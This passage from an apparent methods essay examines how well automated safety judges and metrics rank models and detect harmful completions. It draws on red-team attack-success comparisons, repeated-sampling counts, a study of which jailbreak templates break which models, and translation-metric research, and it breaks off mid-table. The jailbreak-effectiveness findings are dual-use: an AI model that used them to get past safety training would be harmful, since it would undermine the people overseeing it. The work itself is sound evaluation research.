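The linear relationship between harm rate and flag rate depends on the judge having the same error rates on every model. Suppose instead that the judge catches 95% of harmful completions from both model A and model B, but wrongly flags 4% of A's harmless completions and only 1% of B's. Each model writes 10,000 completions.

| Model | Harm rate | Harmful and flagged | Harmless but flagged | Flag rate | Precision |
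|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 190 | 392 | 5.8% | 33% |
| B | 3% | 285 | 97 | 3.8% | 75% |

This detector is good on both models, with an AUROC of about 0.96 on A and 0.97 on B. But it makes A look considerably more harmful than B, even though B produces 50% more harm. It catches 95 more harmful completions from B than from A, but these are outnumbered by its 295 extra false alarms on A.

Jiapeng Li separates the two effects algebraically. The difference between the flag rates equals J times the true difference in harm, plus a term for the change in the judge's error rates. Going from A to B, the first term is 0.91 × 1 point, or +0.91 points. The second is the 3-point fall in the false positive rate times the 97% of B's completions that are harmless, or −2.91 points. The sum is −2.0 points. For these two models, any fall of more than 0.94 points in the false positive rate would have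 reversed the ranking.

When most completions are harmless, a difference in the detector's false positive rate between two models shifts the gap between their flag rates by almost the same amount. The true differences between models are small because all their harm rates are small. Mostly safe models of similar quality are therefore the hardest to rank by flag rate, even with a detector that works well on each.

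Equal overall accuracy doesn't solve the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two equally unsafe systems, each with a true attack success rate of 0.5, and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The measured rates are 0.46 for the first system and 0.60 for the second. Under the flag-rate equation, these figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the second. The judge misses more harm in the first system and raises more false alarms in the second, but its total error rate is the same on both.

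Chouldechova and colleagues also collect cases from published red-teaming. One team noticed that its judges often mistook a particular safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for harm, a mistake they rarely made with other models. In the same team's results, a judge based on fixed rules put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. The two judges disagree about which model is safer, so at least one has the order wrong.

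A judge's accuracy can vary with the model it is judging. In the human-labeled data from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one widely used judge was right on 45% of outputs from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of outputs from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model when the harmful requests had not been reworded. Guessing would score 50% on this balanced data. Both figures are probably lower than the judge's accuracy in ordinary use, because the sample contains only outputs that another judge had flagged, which excludes most obvious refusals. The gap is still a reason to be cautious about using this judge to compare the two models.

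Judges of task success behave similarly. Jiapeng Li compared two customer-service agents whose true success rates, measured from the final state of a database, differed by nine points. One judge reversed the order because it penalized a procedural habit unrelated to success. In a larger test on programming tasks, three judges ranked 35 agents fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79. But when Li used the same judges to compare 20 pairs of successive versions, 32 of the 60 comparisons had a detectable error because the judge treated the two versions differently. A fairly high correlation across a wide range of models is therefore poor evidence that a metric can compare two similar ones.

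The size of the problem also varies by subject. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges mark exam answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In mathematics, the better judge's J was 0.64 on one model and 0.67 on the other. In biology, the same judge's J was 0.18 on Gemma's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's. An analyst can correct a flag rate for known errors, but Fiedler found that using the same error rates for both models could produce a confident estimate with the wrong sign.

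If the red team uses the same judge as the metric, or one with similar biases, both would overstate the harm from model A, so a correlation between the metric and the red-team results won't reveal the mistake.

### Equal averages from different prompts

The last example needs no metric, because the problem is in the red-team result itself. Models A and B get the same 100 harmful prompts. Model A gives a harmful answer to each prompt 1% of the time. Model B always gives a harmful answer to one prompt and never to the other 99. Both models have an average harm rate of 1%.

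Many red-team studies sample several responses to each prompt and count the prompt as a success if any response is harmful. If a prompt produces a harmful response with probability p on each try, it produces at least one in N independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Responses per prompt | A: prompts that fail at least once | B: prompts that fail at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
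| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 1% |
| 392 | 98% | 1% |

The two models tie if the red team counts single responses, but A looks 98 times worse if the red team counts a prompt as failed after at least one success in 392 responses. The order can also reverse. A third model that always failed on five prompts and never on the rest would be five times as harmful as A by the first count and about a twentieth as harmful by the second. A metric that averages scores over single completions could therefore match the ranking from a red team that uses the first count and reverse the ranking from one that uses the second.

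The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined. The researchers who made the comparison reported success rates of 0.89 for their own red-teaming method and 0.31 for an older one, both on the chat version of Llama 2 13B. For the new method, they sampled 392 responses to each prompt (eight under each of 49 settings) and used a classifier to pick the one most likely to count as a success. For the older method, they sampled one response per prompt. The comparison therefore can't show that the new method is better. If a prompt had a 1% chance of success on each response, it would succeed 98% of the time under the first rule and 1% of the time under the second.

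In the temperature experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, a real model became less like B in the table and more like A as the temperature rose. Its average success rate stayed near 0.2 at all but the highest temperatures, but many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance of success to a small one, so the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose. The smaller 7B chat model followed this pattern less closely, and its average success rate also rose with temperature.

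Larsen's data also show less consistency at higher temperatures. The share of prompts whose label changed between random seeds rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. A single answer matched the verdict based on many samples 98.7% of the time at the lowest temperature and 90.3% at the highest.

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) measured the difference between the two counts on 5,694 safety prompts. They sampled five responses to each prompt in one run and 150 in another.

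| Model | Unsafe responses, 5 samples | Unsafe responses, 150 samples | Prompts that failed, 5 samples | Prompts that failed, 150 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.50% | 7.54% | 771 | 1,554 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.63% | 0.63% | 84 | 290 |

Five samples per prompt were plenty to estimate each model's average, but they missed half of the prompts on which Qwen could fail and more than two-thirds of those on which Gemma could. A validator who used labels from those five samples to test whether a metric finds dangerous prompts would wrongly penalize the metric for flagging hundreds of dangerous prompts.

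Some of the additional failures are surely mistakes by the judge. When one of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand, 81% of those the judge had called failures were real. False alarms accumulate over repeated samples just as real failures do. A judge with a 1% false positive rate would flag at least one of 392 responses on 98% of prompts, even if the model never wrote anything harmful. Taking more samples per prompt therefore calls for a more accurate judge.

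The spread of failures over prompts also limits how well a metric can perform. A metric that uses only the prompt could be perfect on model B, because a single prompt accounts for all the harm. On model A, every prompt is equally likely to produce a harmful answer, so no such metric could have an AUROC above 0.50, and a poor result would be due to the model rather than the metric.

Real models seem to fall between these extremes. Broadwater and Broadwater took the prompts that had not failed in five tries and ranked them by a risk score computed from their wording and meaning. The top tenth contained 25% of the prompts on which Qwen later failed and 19% of those on which Gemma did, while a random tenth would contain 10% on average. A prompt's text therefore helps somewhat in predicting whether it will fail, but most of the prompts that later failed were outside the top tenth.

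## Compare with studies that measured both levels

It takes human ratings of individual outputs from many models, not invented examples, to show how often a metric ranks models well but misjudges single completions. Machine translation has the longest record of this kind, because WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, has compared automatic metrics with human ratings for well over a decade.

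### Four correlations from one set of ratings

At WMT, many systems translate the same source texts, which the organizers divide into segments. (Segments were single sentences until 2024 and are now closer to paragraphs.) People rate the translations, and metrics score them. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) describes four correlations that researchers calculate from such data.

| Calculation | What it correlates | Counterpart for a safety metric |
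|---|---|---|
| System level | Each system's average score and average rating | Between-model correlation |
| No grouping | All translations at once | Pooled correlation |
| Grouped by system | One system's translations of different segments, averaged over systems | Within-model correlation |
| Grouped by segment | Different systems' translations of one segment, averaged over segments | Comparison of several models' answers to one prompt |

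WMT's organizers have usually grouped "segment-level" results by segment, although they used no grouping in 2021 and all three methods in 2022. Results grouped by segment don't show whether a metric can filter one model's completions, which is what the engineer needs to know. The score described earlier, which only identifies the model, would do quite well under this grouping because better systems tend to translate any given segment better.

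Without grouping, most comparisons have little to do with either question. For English to German in 2022, an ungrouped rank correlation compared 169 million pairs of translations. Only 12 million of those pairs came from the same system, and only 120,000 came from the same segment. The remaining pairs, about 93% of the total, compared different systems' translations of different segments.

A metric can achieve a respectable pooled correlation without using the translations. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) examined a score deliberately limited to the source text. On English-to-German data from 2024, its pooled correlation with human ratings was 0.262, which ranked it 13th of 26 metrics, ahead of YiSi-1 and BERTScore, two established metrics that compare each translation with a human one. Its correlation within segments was 0.000, since it gives every translation of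 a segment the same score. The pooled correlation reflected which texts are hard to translate, so grouping by system would not reveal the problem either.

The choice of grouping also changes which metric looks best. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) combined the same four calculations with three correlation coefficients and applied all 12 combinations to 32 metrics. On a standard summarization data set, no two combinations put the metrics in the same order, and the orders differed more when the grouping changed than when the coefficient did. Gao and colleagues favor the pooled Pearson correlation, partly because it ranked the metrics most consistently when they split the data in half. That consistency is a weak reason to prefer it, because a metric that detects hard texts will get credit for doing so in both halves.

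### What the translation contests found

In 2025, the metrics that were best at comparing translation systems were often mediocre at comparing individual translations. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, tested metrics on 16 language pairs, with output from about 20 systems for each pair. At the system level, they checked whether a metric was as confident as the human raters that one system was better than another, a measure on which guessing scores about 0.5. At the segment level, they counted how often the metric and the raters agreed on which of two translations of the same segment was better, or that the two were tied.

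The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs that had human translations for comparison. Metrics share a rank if the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

| Metric | How it works | System level (rank) | Segment level (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted language model | 0.849 (1) | 0.489 (18) |
| TASER-Ref | Reasoning model | 0.846 (1) | 0.549 (5) |
| Claude 4 | Prompted language model | 0.833 (2) | 0.352 (31) |
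| YiSi-1 | Similarity to a human translation | 0.791 (4) | 0.558 (1) |
| COMET-22 | Model trained on earlier ratings | 0.709 (9) | 0.539 (8) |
| Sentinel-cand | Reads the translation but not the source | 0.572 (16) | 0.494 (17) |

The two columns use different scales, so the drop from 0.849 to 0.489 means nothing in itself, and the ranks are more informative. GPT-4.1 ranked first at identifying the better system, but it was slightly worse than sentinel-cand at ordering translations of the same segment, even though sentinel-cand can't measure accuracy because its input doesn't include the original text. TASER-Ref did well at both tasks, so there is no general trade-off between them.

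Lavie and colleagues mention harder texts, longer segments and a wider range of languages than in earlier years as possible causes, but don't settle on one. Coarse scoring may also contribute. Language models that grade on a scale tend to reuse a few round numbers, which produces many ties. On the 2022 data, Deutsch and colleagues found that GEMBA, a metric that prompts a language model, gave equal scores to 51% to 60% of pairs of translations of the same segment, while COMET-22 tied at most 1.3%. Human raters in 2025 tied about a fifth of pairs. WMT's procedure can treat nearly equal scores as ties, but it can't break ties that a metric made.

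Coarse scores cause few problems at the system level, because averages over hundreds of segments rarely tie. Similarly, a safety judge that grades harm from 1 to 5 could rank models finely, but an engineer using it as a filter would have only a few thresholds to choose from.

The segment-level results also depend heavily on the data. For the two language pairs without human translations, which YiSi-1 can't score, GPT-4.1 ranked second at the system level and fourth at the segment level. YiSi-1, the segment-level winner in 2025, ranked 17th of 26 on the same type of measure for English to German in 2024. A metric's good performance on one dataset is therefore limited evidence of how well it will do on another.

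WMT (2026) made detection a separate contest, asking entrants to label each translation as error-free or not so that error-free ones could be published without human checking. A translation counts as error-free if its rater gave it at least 85 out of 100 and marked no errors. The main measure is the Matthews correlation, the Pearson correlation between two yes-or-no variables. The organizers chose it because they expected one class to be much more common than the other. If most translations have errors, a detector that labels everything as faulty can be highly accurate, but it gets no credit on this measure.

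Developers could enter an ordinary quality score too, but the rules for the score-prediction task, also from WMT (2026), required them to name a threshold for it. The engineer in the opening example would also have to choose a threshold, and could not get one from a ranking of ten models.

### When one score means different things

A metric can agree well with human ratings of single translations and still put systems in the wrong order. Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, attribute this to the same score meaning different things for different systems. They studied XCOMET, the best metric in the 2023 contest, on Chinese-to-English translations by 15 systems. Its correlation with human ratings of single translations was 0.65, which is high for this task.

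For each system, von Däniken and colleagues estimated the average human rating that corresponded to each XCOMET score. Raters subtract one point for a minor error and five for a major one. A score of 0.7 corresponded to a rating of −5.2 for Lan-BridgeMT, the system raters liked best, and −10.2 for NLLB-Greedy, the one they liked least. The same score therefore meant roughly one major error in Lan-BridgeMT's translations and two in NLLB-Greedy's.

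To measure the effect on rankings, they fitted a single curve to the data from all the systems and used it to convert XCOMET scores into expected human ratings.

| System | Actual average rating | Rating expected from XCOMET | Human rank | XCOMET rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan-BridgeMT | −2.10 | −2.92 | 1 | 2 |
| NLLB-Greedy | −6.57 | −4.58 | 15 | 12 |

The gap between these systems was 4.5 points in the human ratings but only 1.7 in the converted scores. Von Däniken and colleagues propose reporting the range of such errors alongside a metric's correlation. For XCOMET, the errors ran from 0.8 points too low to 2.0 points too high.

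Von Däniken and colleagues compare a metric to a measuring stick, which should not change length with the object it measures. This comparison is a little too strict, because a judge with identical error rates on every model still has a different precision on each if their harm rates differ, as the earlier example of four models showed. So some of XCOMET's apparent inconsistency would remain even if it made the same kinds of error on every system.

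However, equal error rates would not explain why NLLB-Greedy ranked above three better systems. XCOMET probably penalized NLLB-Greedy's mistakes less than those of the other systems. Chance may also have contributed, because the four systems' average scores differed by no more than 0.011. Either way, an engineer who applies one threshold to several models should expect a different precision on each.

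Deviyani and Diaz (2025), in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*, looked for the same problem without human raters. They damaged translations, such as by dropping or swapping words, and checked whether each metric scored the original above the damaged copy. Every metric's accuracy varied significantly with the system that had written the translation. The ranking of the metrics also changed, so the best metric for one system was not always best for another. Artificial damage may be easier or harder to spot than systems' real mistakes, but the method is cheap enough to try on a safety metric before paying for labels.

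Developers can make a metric less reliable by optimizing their systems to score well on it. When Lavie and colleagues left out translation systems optimized this way, COMET-22's system-level result rose from 0.709 to 0.770. The result for chrF, a simple metric that counts shared sequences of characters, stayed at 0.79. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) describes a more extreme case from research on search engines. One team built an entry specifically to score well with a publicly known automatic judge, and it placed 5th under that judge but 28th under human assessors. A laboratory that trains its models to score well on a safety metric can't assume that last year's between-model correlation still holds.

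Closely matched systems are hard to rank in summarization too, as they were for the judges of programming agents. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, studied ROUGE, which scores a summary by the words it shares with a human-written one. For pairs of systems less than 0.5 ROUGE points apart, their best estimate of the correlation between ROUGE and human judgments was close to zero. Published improvements at the time averaged about 0.5 points.

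### Language models as judges

Mathematics is a cleaner test than translation because a computer can check the answers. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gave language-model judges two models' answers to the same problem and asked which, if either, was correct. The study used three collections of problems and paired eight models. The judges consistently identified the model that was better on average.

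The judges did much worse on individual problems where only the weaker model was right, with accuracy often below 20%. More generally, when exactly one answer was correct, the judges' accuracy correlated closely with how much better or worse the model that gave it was overall than the other model (squared correlation above 0.78). The judges seem to have responded partly to the way capable models write. Stephan and colleagues could predict 70% to 75% of the verdicts from simple features of style, such as sequences of parts of speech.

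This is close to the invented score that only identified the model. Favoring the stronger model usually works and ranks the models correctly, but it fails on the problems where a judge could add information beyond which model is better. Using the judges to choose between two answers did not reliably improve the results. Stephan and colleagues had more success when they let the judge solve the problem itself and took a majority vote among the three answers.

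Open-ended requests have no answer key, so researchers compare judges with human preferences. In *JuStRank*, Gera and colleagues (2025) tested 48 judges, each a model combined with a way of getting scores from it, by how well they reproduced a public leaderboard's ranking of systems. They found that accuracy on single verdicts and accuracy in ranking systems can diverge. However, the leaderboard's votes were on different requests from the ones the judges saw, so some of the divergence could come from the difference in data.

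Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, removed that difference by measuring both levels on the same items. Their data came from the website Chatbot Arena. In each contest there, called a battle, a user enters a request, sees answers from two anonymous systems and votes for one. Five judges assessed 4,000 battles among nine systems, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. If a judge changed its choice when the order changed, Han and Kim counted a tie.

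Before collecting the results, they registered a prediction that judges would agree poorly with single votes but still rank the systems much as the voters did. They measured agreement on battles with Cohen's kappa (κ) and agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau (τ). Tau is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Judge | κ with votes | τ with voters' ranking | System pairs in the wrong order, of 36 |
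|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

The median κ was low, as predicted, at 0.22, but the median τ was only 0.67, below Han and Kim's threshold of 0.8. Agreement on single battles was weak, yet the rankings were good for Flash-Lite and Haiku, mediocre for Sonnet and Opus, and very poor for Luna. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so its result may reflect that setting rather than the model.

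The κ values are low partly because the reference for each battle was a single user's vote. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Arena team in which, even when 12 judges all chose the same answer, the voter agreed with them only 60.6% of the time. Some voters surely had unusual tastes or voted carelessly, and a perfect judge would disagree with them. Han and Kim also left out battles in which the user declared a tie, so every tie by a judge counted against it. A judge with a low κ on this data may therefore still be good, and a high τ shows only that a judge's preferences resemble those of Arena voters.

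Averaging over battles removes much of the noise in individual votes but not a judge's preference for particular systems. In battles between Anthropic's systems and another company's, Luna scored Anthropic's systems 0.245 higher than the voters did, on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. Opus and Sonnet ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth of nine, while the voters ranked it seventh.

Collecting more verdicts doesn't fix this. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of systems where voters clearly preferred one system to the other. Haiku and Flash-Lite each needed only 25 verdicts to reproduce that preference reliably on 22 pairs. Human voting itself needed samples of 50 or more votes on eight pairs. Luna still failed on 16 pairs at the largest sample sizes tested, up to 100 verdicts per pair. A validator who finds that a safety judge misranks two models should therefore check how it treats each model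 before paying for a larger sample.

Nine systems are also too few for τ to show what kind of mistakes a judge makes. Each judge's τ was within the range that Han and Kim would expect if its disagreements with voters were random. Han and Kim could see the judges' preferences for particular companies only by examining individual battles.

### Which prompts break which models

In safety, what makes a model fail often is not always what determines which prompts it fails on, so the two levels can differ even before any metric is applied. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using 150 small models of one billion parameters each. They started from 25 data recipes, each a different selection of pretraining text. Each recipe had three pretraining runs that differed only in their random seed, and two copies of each run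 received the same safety training with the examples in a different order.

Each model answered 3,212 adversarial prompts 20 times, for a total of about 9.6 million responses. A separate model, WildGuard, judged whether each response was a refusal. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its coherent responses that were not refusals. Chang and colleagues then correlated these rates across prompts for every pair of models, correcting for the noise from taking only 20 samples per prompt.

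| What the two models share | Correlation of per-prompt failure rates | Failure rate on the first model's worst tenth of prompts, relative to the first model | Chance that a prompt with at least 90% failure on one is equally bad on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 | 99% | 75% |
| Data only | 0.811 | 93% | 61% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 92% | 59% |

Changing the pretraining run made a large difference to which prompts broke a model, and changing the data as well made little further difference. For average failure rates, however, the data recipe explained 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run 32%, and the order of the safety training examples 19%. The 49% is a rough estimate, with an interval from 12% to 70%, but it suggests that data has much more influence on how often a model fails than on which prompts it fails on. A metric that detected some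 property of the training data might therefore rank models fairly well without helping to find the prompts that break any one of them.

One reading of these results is that most of what a red team learns about one model applies to others. Even models that shared neither a training run nor training data with the first model failed on its worst prompts 92% as often as it did. A list of dangerous prompts from one of these models would be a good starting point for testing another.

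On the other reading, the details change too much to rely on. Many of the prompts combined a harmful request with one of 91 reusable templates. The template that worked best on one model also worked best on a copy of the same pretraining run in 67% of pairs, compared with 27% for a different run from the same data. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed about a quarter of the time on a different run and 2.2% of the time on a copy of the same run.

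Both readings are correct because they concern different parts of the same data. A correlation of 0.811 means that one model's failure rates account for about two-thirds of the variance in another's. That is enough to separate generally dangerous prompts from generally safe ones, but not to identify the single best of 91 templates, because the leading templates score so similarly that a small change can reorder them. Some of the correlation also comes from patterns common to nearly all the models, such as plainly worded requests being easy to refuse. When Chang and colleagues removed the overall effects of template and request, the gap between copies of one run and separate runs grew from 0.21 to 0.53.

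A metric that uses only the prompt can capture only what the models have in common. If a developer tunes such a metric on one model's failures, it may look better on that model than on the next one, even if both had the same training data. The developer therefore needs some new labels for each new pretraining run.

The judge's errors also had different effects at the two levels. WildGuard missed many refusals and put the average failure rate at 53%, almost twice the 28% estimated after a correction based on human labels. But people who labeled 1,200 responses from four of the models confirmed that copies of one run resembled each other more than separate runs did. The difference in correlation was 0.16 with their labels and 0.20 with WildGuard's.

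All 150 models were small and came from one family, and in the main comparison they had the same safety data. The 0.779 may therefore overstate how much models from different laboratories have in common. Failing to refuse also doesn't always cause harm, because a model can go along with a request and still write something useless.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers face a similar problem. Survival can take years to observe, so trials often use a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement such as whether a tumor shrank. A surrogate can predict very well which patients will do badly but fail to predict which treatments help. After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that suppressed those heartbeats, and more patients died on two of the drugs than on placebo.

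In *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (2000), Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues proposed validating a surrogate separately at two levels. At the patient level, they measure how closely the surrogate and the true outcome agree among individuals, after adjusting for the trial and the treatment. At the trial level, they measure how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true outcome, using many trials or many centers within a trial. The two results are not interchangeable, because a doctor advising a patient needs the patient-level one and a regulator deciding whether to approve a drug needs the trial-level one.

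Buyse and colleagues applied this approach to colorectal cancer in the same year, using data on 3,791 patients from 25 randomized trials. Patients whose tumors responded to chemotherapy lived longer. But the treatments' effects on tumor response explained less than half of the variation between trials in how much they extended survival. Tumor response was therefore a poor guide to how much a new treatment would lengthen life.

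For a safety metric, completions correspond to patients. A trial measures the effect of a change, so it corresponds to a comparison between two versions of a model, such as before and after a round of safety training. A developer could collect many such pairs and test whether the change in average score predicts the change in harm rate. This test is harder than correlating the averages of ten unrelated models, but it is closer to what a laboratory does when it judges whether a training run made a model worse. The equivalent of the patient-level test would still need labeled completions from within each version.

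## Design an evaluation with models, prompts and repeated samples

To test both ranking and detection, an evaluator needs metric scores and harm labels for the same completions from several models. The evaluator must choose the models, the prompts, the number of samples per prompt, the judges, and the completions that people will label. The choice of completions to label comes last because human labels are usually the scarcest resource and their best use depends on the earlier choices.

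### Models and prompts

The models should resemble those the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about. A laboratory that wants to compare its own successive releases learns little from 20 unrelated models, which differ far more than two releases do. An evaluator making a claim about models in general needs models from many developers, and near-copies add little evidence. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied 14 models in three prompt configurations each, for a total of 42 systems. For a claim about models, the sample size is closer to 14 than to 42.

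The prompts should resemble those the model will receive in use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared wording, prompts within the sets had an average similarity of 0.18, but their average similarity to the real queries was 0.06. The queries came from ordinary use, so the public sets may still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this.

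In a crossed design, every model answers the same prompts, so a prompt's general difficulty cancels out when the evaluator compares two models. In a nested design, each model gets its own prompts, as happens when red-teamers adapt their prompts to the model they are testing. A model may then look worse only because its prompts were harder.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates how much paired comparisons and repeated samples help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If an analyst ignores that two models answered the same problems, their scores must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points. Also averaging many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

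### Variance components and samples per prompt

Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates how much each source of error contributes to a score. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) gives an example in which students write essays on several prompts and several raters score them. With three prompts and two raters, the reliability of a student's average is 0.74, so 74% of the variance in averages reflects real differences between students. Doubling the prompts raises it to 0.82, while doubling the raters raises it only to 0.78, because students' relative performance depends more on the prompt than on the rater.

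For a safety evaluation, models take the place of students. The harm label of one completion is the sum of an overall average, an effect of the model, an effect of the prompt, an interaction between the two, and variation between samples. The variance of each effect is called a variance component. Suppose that 30% of completions are harmful, which gives the labels a total variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and that this variance divides as follows.

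| Component | What it measures | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| σ²_m | Some models are more harmful than others | 0.01 |
| σ²_p | Some prompts produce more harm from every model | 0.06 |
| σ²_mp | Some prompts affect particular models more than others | 0.04 |
| σ²_e | One model gives different answers to the same prompt | 0.10 |

When every model answers the same P prompts K times each, the prompt component drops out of comparisons. The standard error of a model's mean, which is the typical size of its random error, is then

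√(σ²_mp/P + σ²_e/(P×K))

With separate prompts for each model, σ²_p/P also goes under the root.

| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Error, shared prompts | Error, separate prompts | Reliability, shared prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.022 | 0.033 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.99 |

The error of a difference between two models is √2 times as large. The second and third designs both use 1,000 completions per model, but new prompts reduce the error much more than repeated samples do. Repeated samples shrink only the second term, so even unlimited samples on 100 prompts would leave an error of 0.02.

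Repeated samples are worthwhile when new prompts are expensive. For a fixed budget, the best number of samples per prompt, K, is the square root of (cost of a prompt / cost of a sample) × (σ²_e / σ²_mp). If writing a prompt costs ten times as much as sampling an answer and the variance ratio is 2.5, the best K is √(10 × 2.5) = 5. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, variation between repeated answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so several samples per prompt are often worthwhile when the prompt set can't grow.

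At least some prompts need repeated samples. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that a single answer per prompt can't show whether a model is unusually weak on that prompt or just gave an unlucky answer. The repeats also have to be newly generated. When Anand called each judge three times on the same answer, 99.8% of the repeats were at first exact copies that the service had stored, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

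Whether σ²_mp counts as error depends on which prompts the claim covers. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the first but not on the second. If only these 100 prompts mattered, the interaction would be part of what the evaluator wants to measure, and the error with ten samples per prompt would fall from 0.022 to 0.010. In Brennan's example, treating the three essay prompts as the only ones of interest raises the reliability from 0.74 to 0.88. A filter has to work on prompts nobody has written yet, so the larger error is usually the right one for safety evaluations.

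### Combining different kinds of harm

Models can also rank differently on different kinds of harm, which makes a combined safety score unreliable. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks. Each model ran on its own and inside three kinds of scaffold, software that adds steps or splits up the task. Across 62,808 results, the benchmark accounted for 19.3% of the variance, the interaction between model and benchmark for 3.0%, and the model for 1.0%. Gemini 3 Pro ranked second on a test of social bias and last on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

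Gringras estimated the reliability of a composite score at 0.000, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.752, and concluded that the models had no consistent "overall safety" to measure. The interval is too wide for that conclusion, since the same data are compatible with a fairly reliable composite. The choice of models may also explain much of the result, because five of the six had overall safety rates between 66.6% and 69.7%, which left little difference to detect.

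Gringras adds that reliability would stay at zero even with 12 benchmarks, but this follows from the estimate of zero variance between models, so it isn't further evidence. The result is still a good reason to validate a metric separately for each kind of harm and to use more than six models.

### Judges

An automatic judge that supplies the harm labels may favor particular models, as some judges did in the Chatbot Arena study. Let σ²_mj be the variance due to these preferences. Anand points out that with one judge, reliability can't exceed σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mj), however many prompts the models answer. For MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, Anand estimated this ceiling at 0.60 for a judge drawn from a pool of nine that included a deliberately weak one, and at 0.80 for a judge drawn from a pool of six current judges.

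The format of the judgment also matters. When Anand's judges compared two answers instead of grading each one, the ceiling rose to 0.99. But in these comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. An evaluator can cancel most of this bias by showing each pair in both orders.

Evaluators can also use several judges without having every judge score every answer. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) rotates the judges across answers so that each judge scores an equal share of every model's output. The test used five models and five judges on MT-Bench, with five judge calls per question. Using a single randomly chosen judge gave a different top model from the full panel in 51% of simulated repetitions, compared with 20% under rotation. Rotation cancels the average differences among judges but not a bias they all share, so validation still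 needs human labels.

### Deciding what people label

Testing whether a metric ranks models correctly requires many models, because the sample size of a between-model correlation is the number of models. Collecting more judgments does little to make up for having few models. Anand's study had 350,000 judgments, enough to estimate the smallest detectable difference between two systems to within about 7%. But its estimate of how much the systems truly varied was based on only 42 systems, and the interval around that estimate was wider than the estimate itself.

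Measuring detection requires many harmful completions from each model, because the true positive rate is calculated from harmful completions alone. If a filter catches 80% of harmful completions, the standard error of the estimated rate is 13 percentage points with ten harmful completions and 6 points with 50. At a harm rate of 1%, finding 50 harmful completions by random sampling would require labeling about 5,000 completions from each model.

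An evaluator can find harmful completions faster by labeling more of those with high scores. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this every day. An item's chance of selection rises with its risk score, but a minimum keeps even the lowest-scoring items eligible. Pinterest then weights each label by one divided by the item's chance of selection. These weights correct for selecting high-scoring items more often, even if the risk score is poor, so an evaluator can safely use the metric under test to choose what to label.

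Suppose one model wrote 10,000 completions, and people label 100 of the 500 with the highest scores and 100 of the rest.

| Scores | Completions | Labeled | Found harmful | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 | 500 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 100 |
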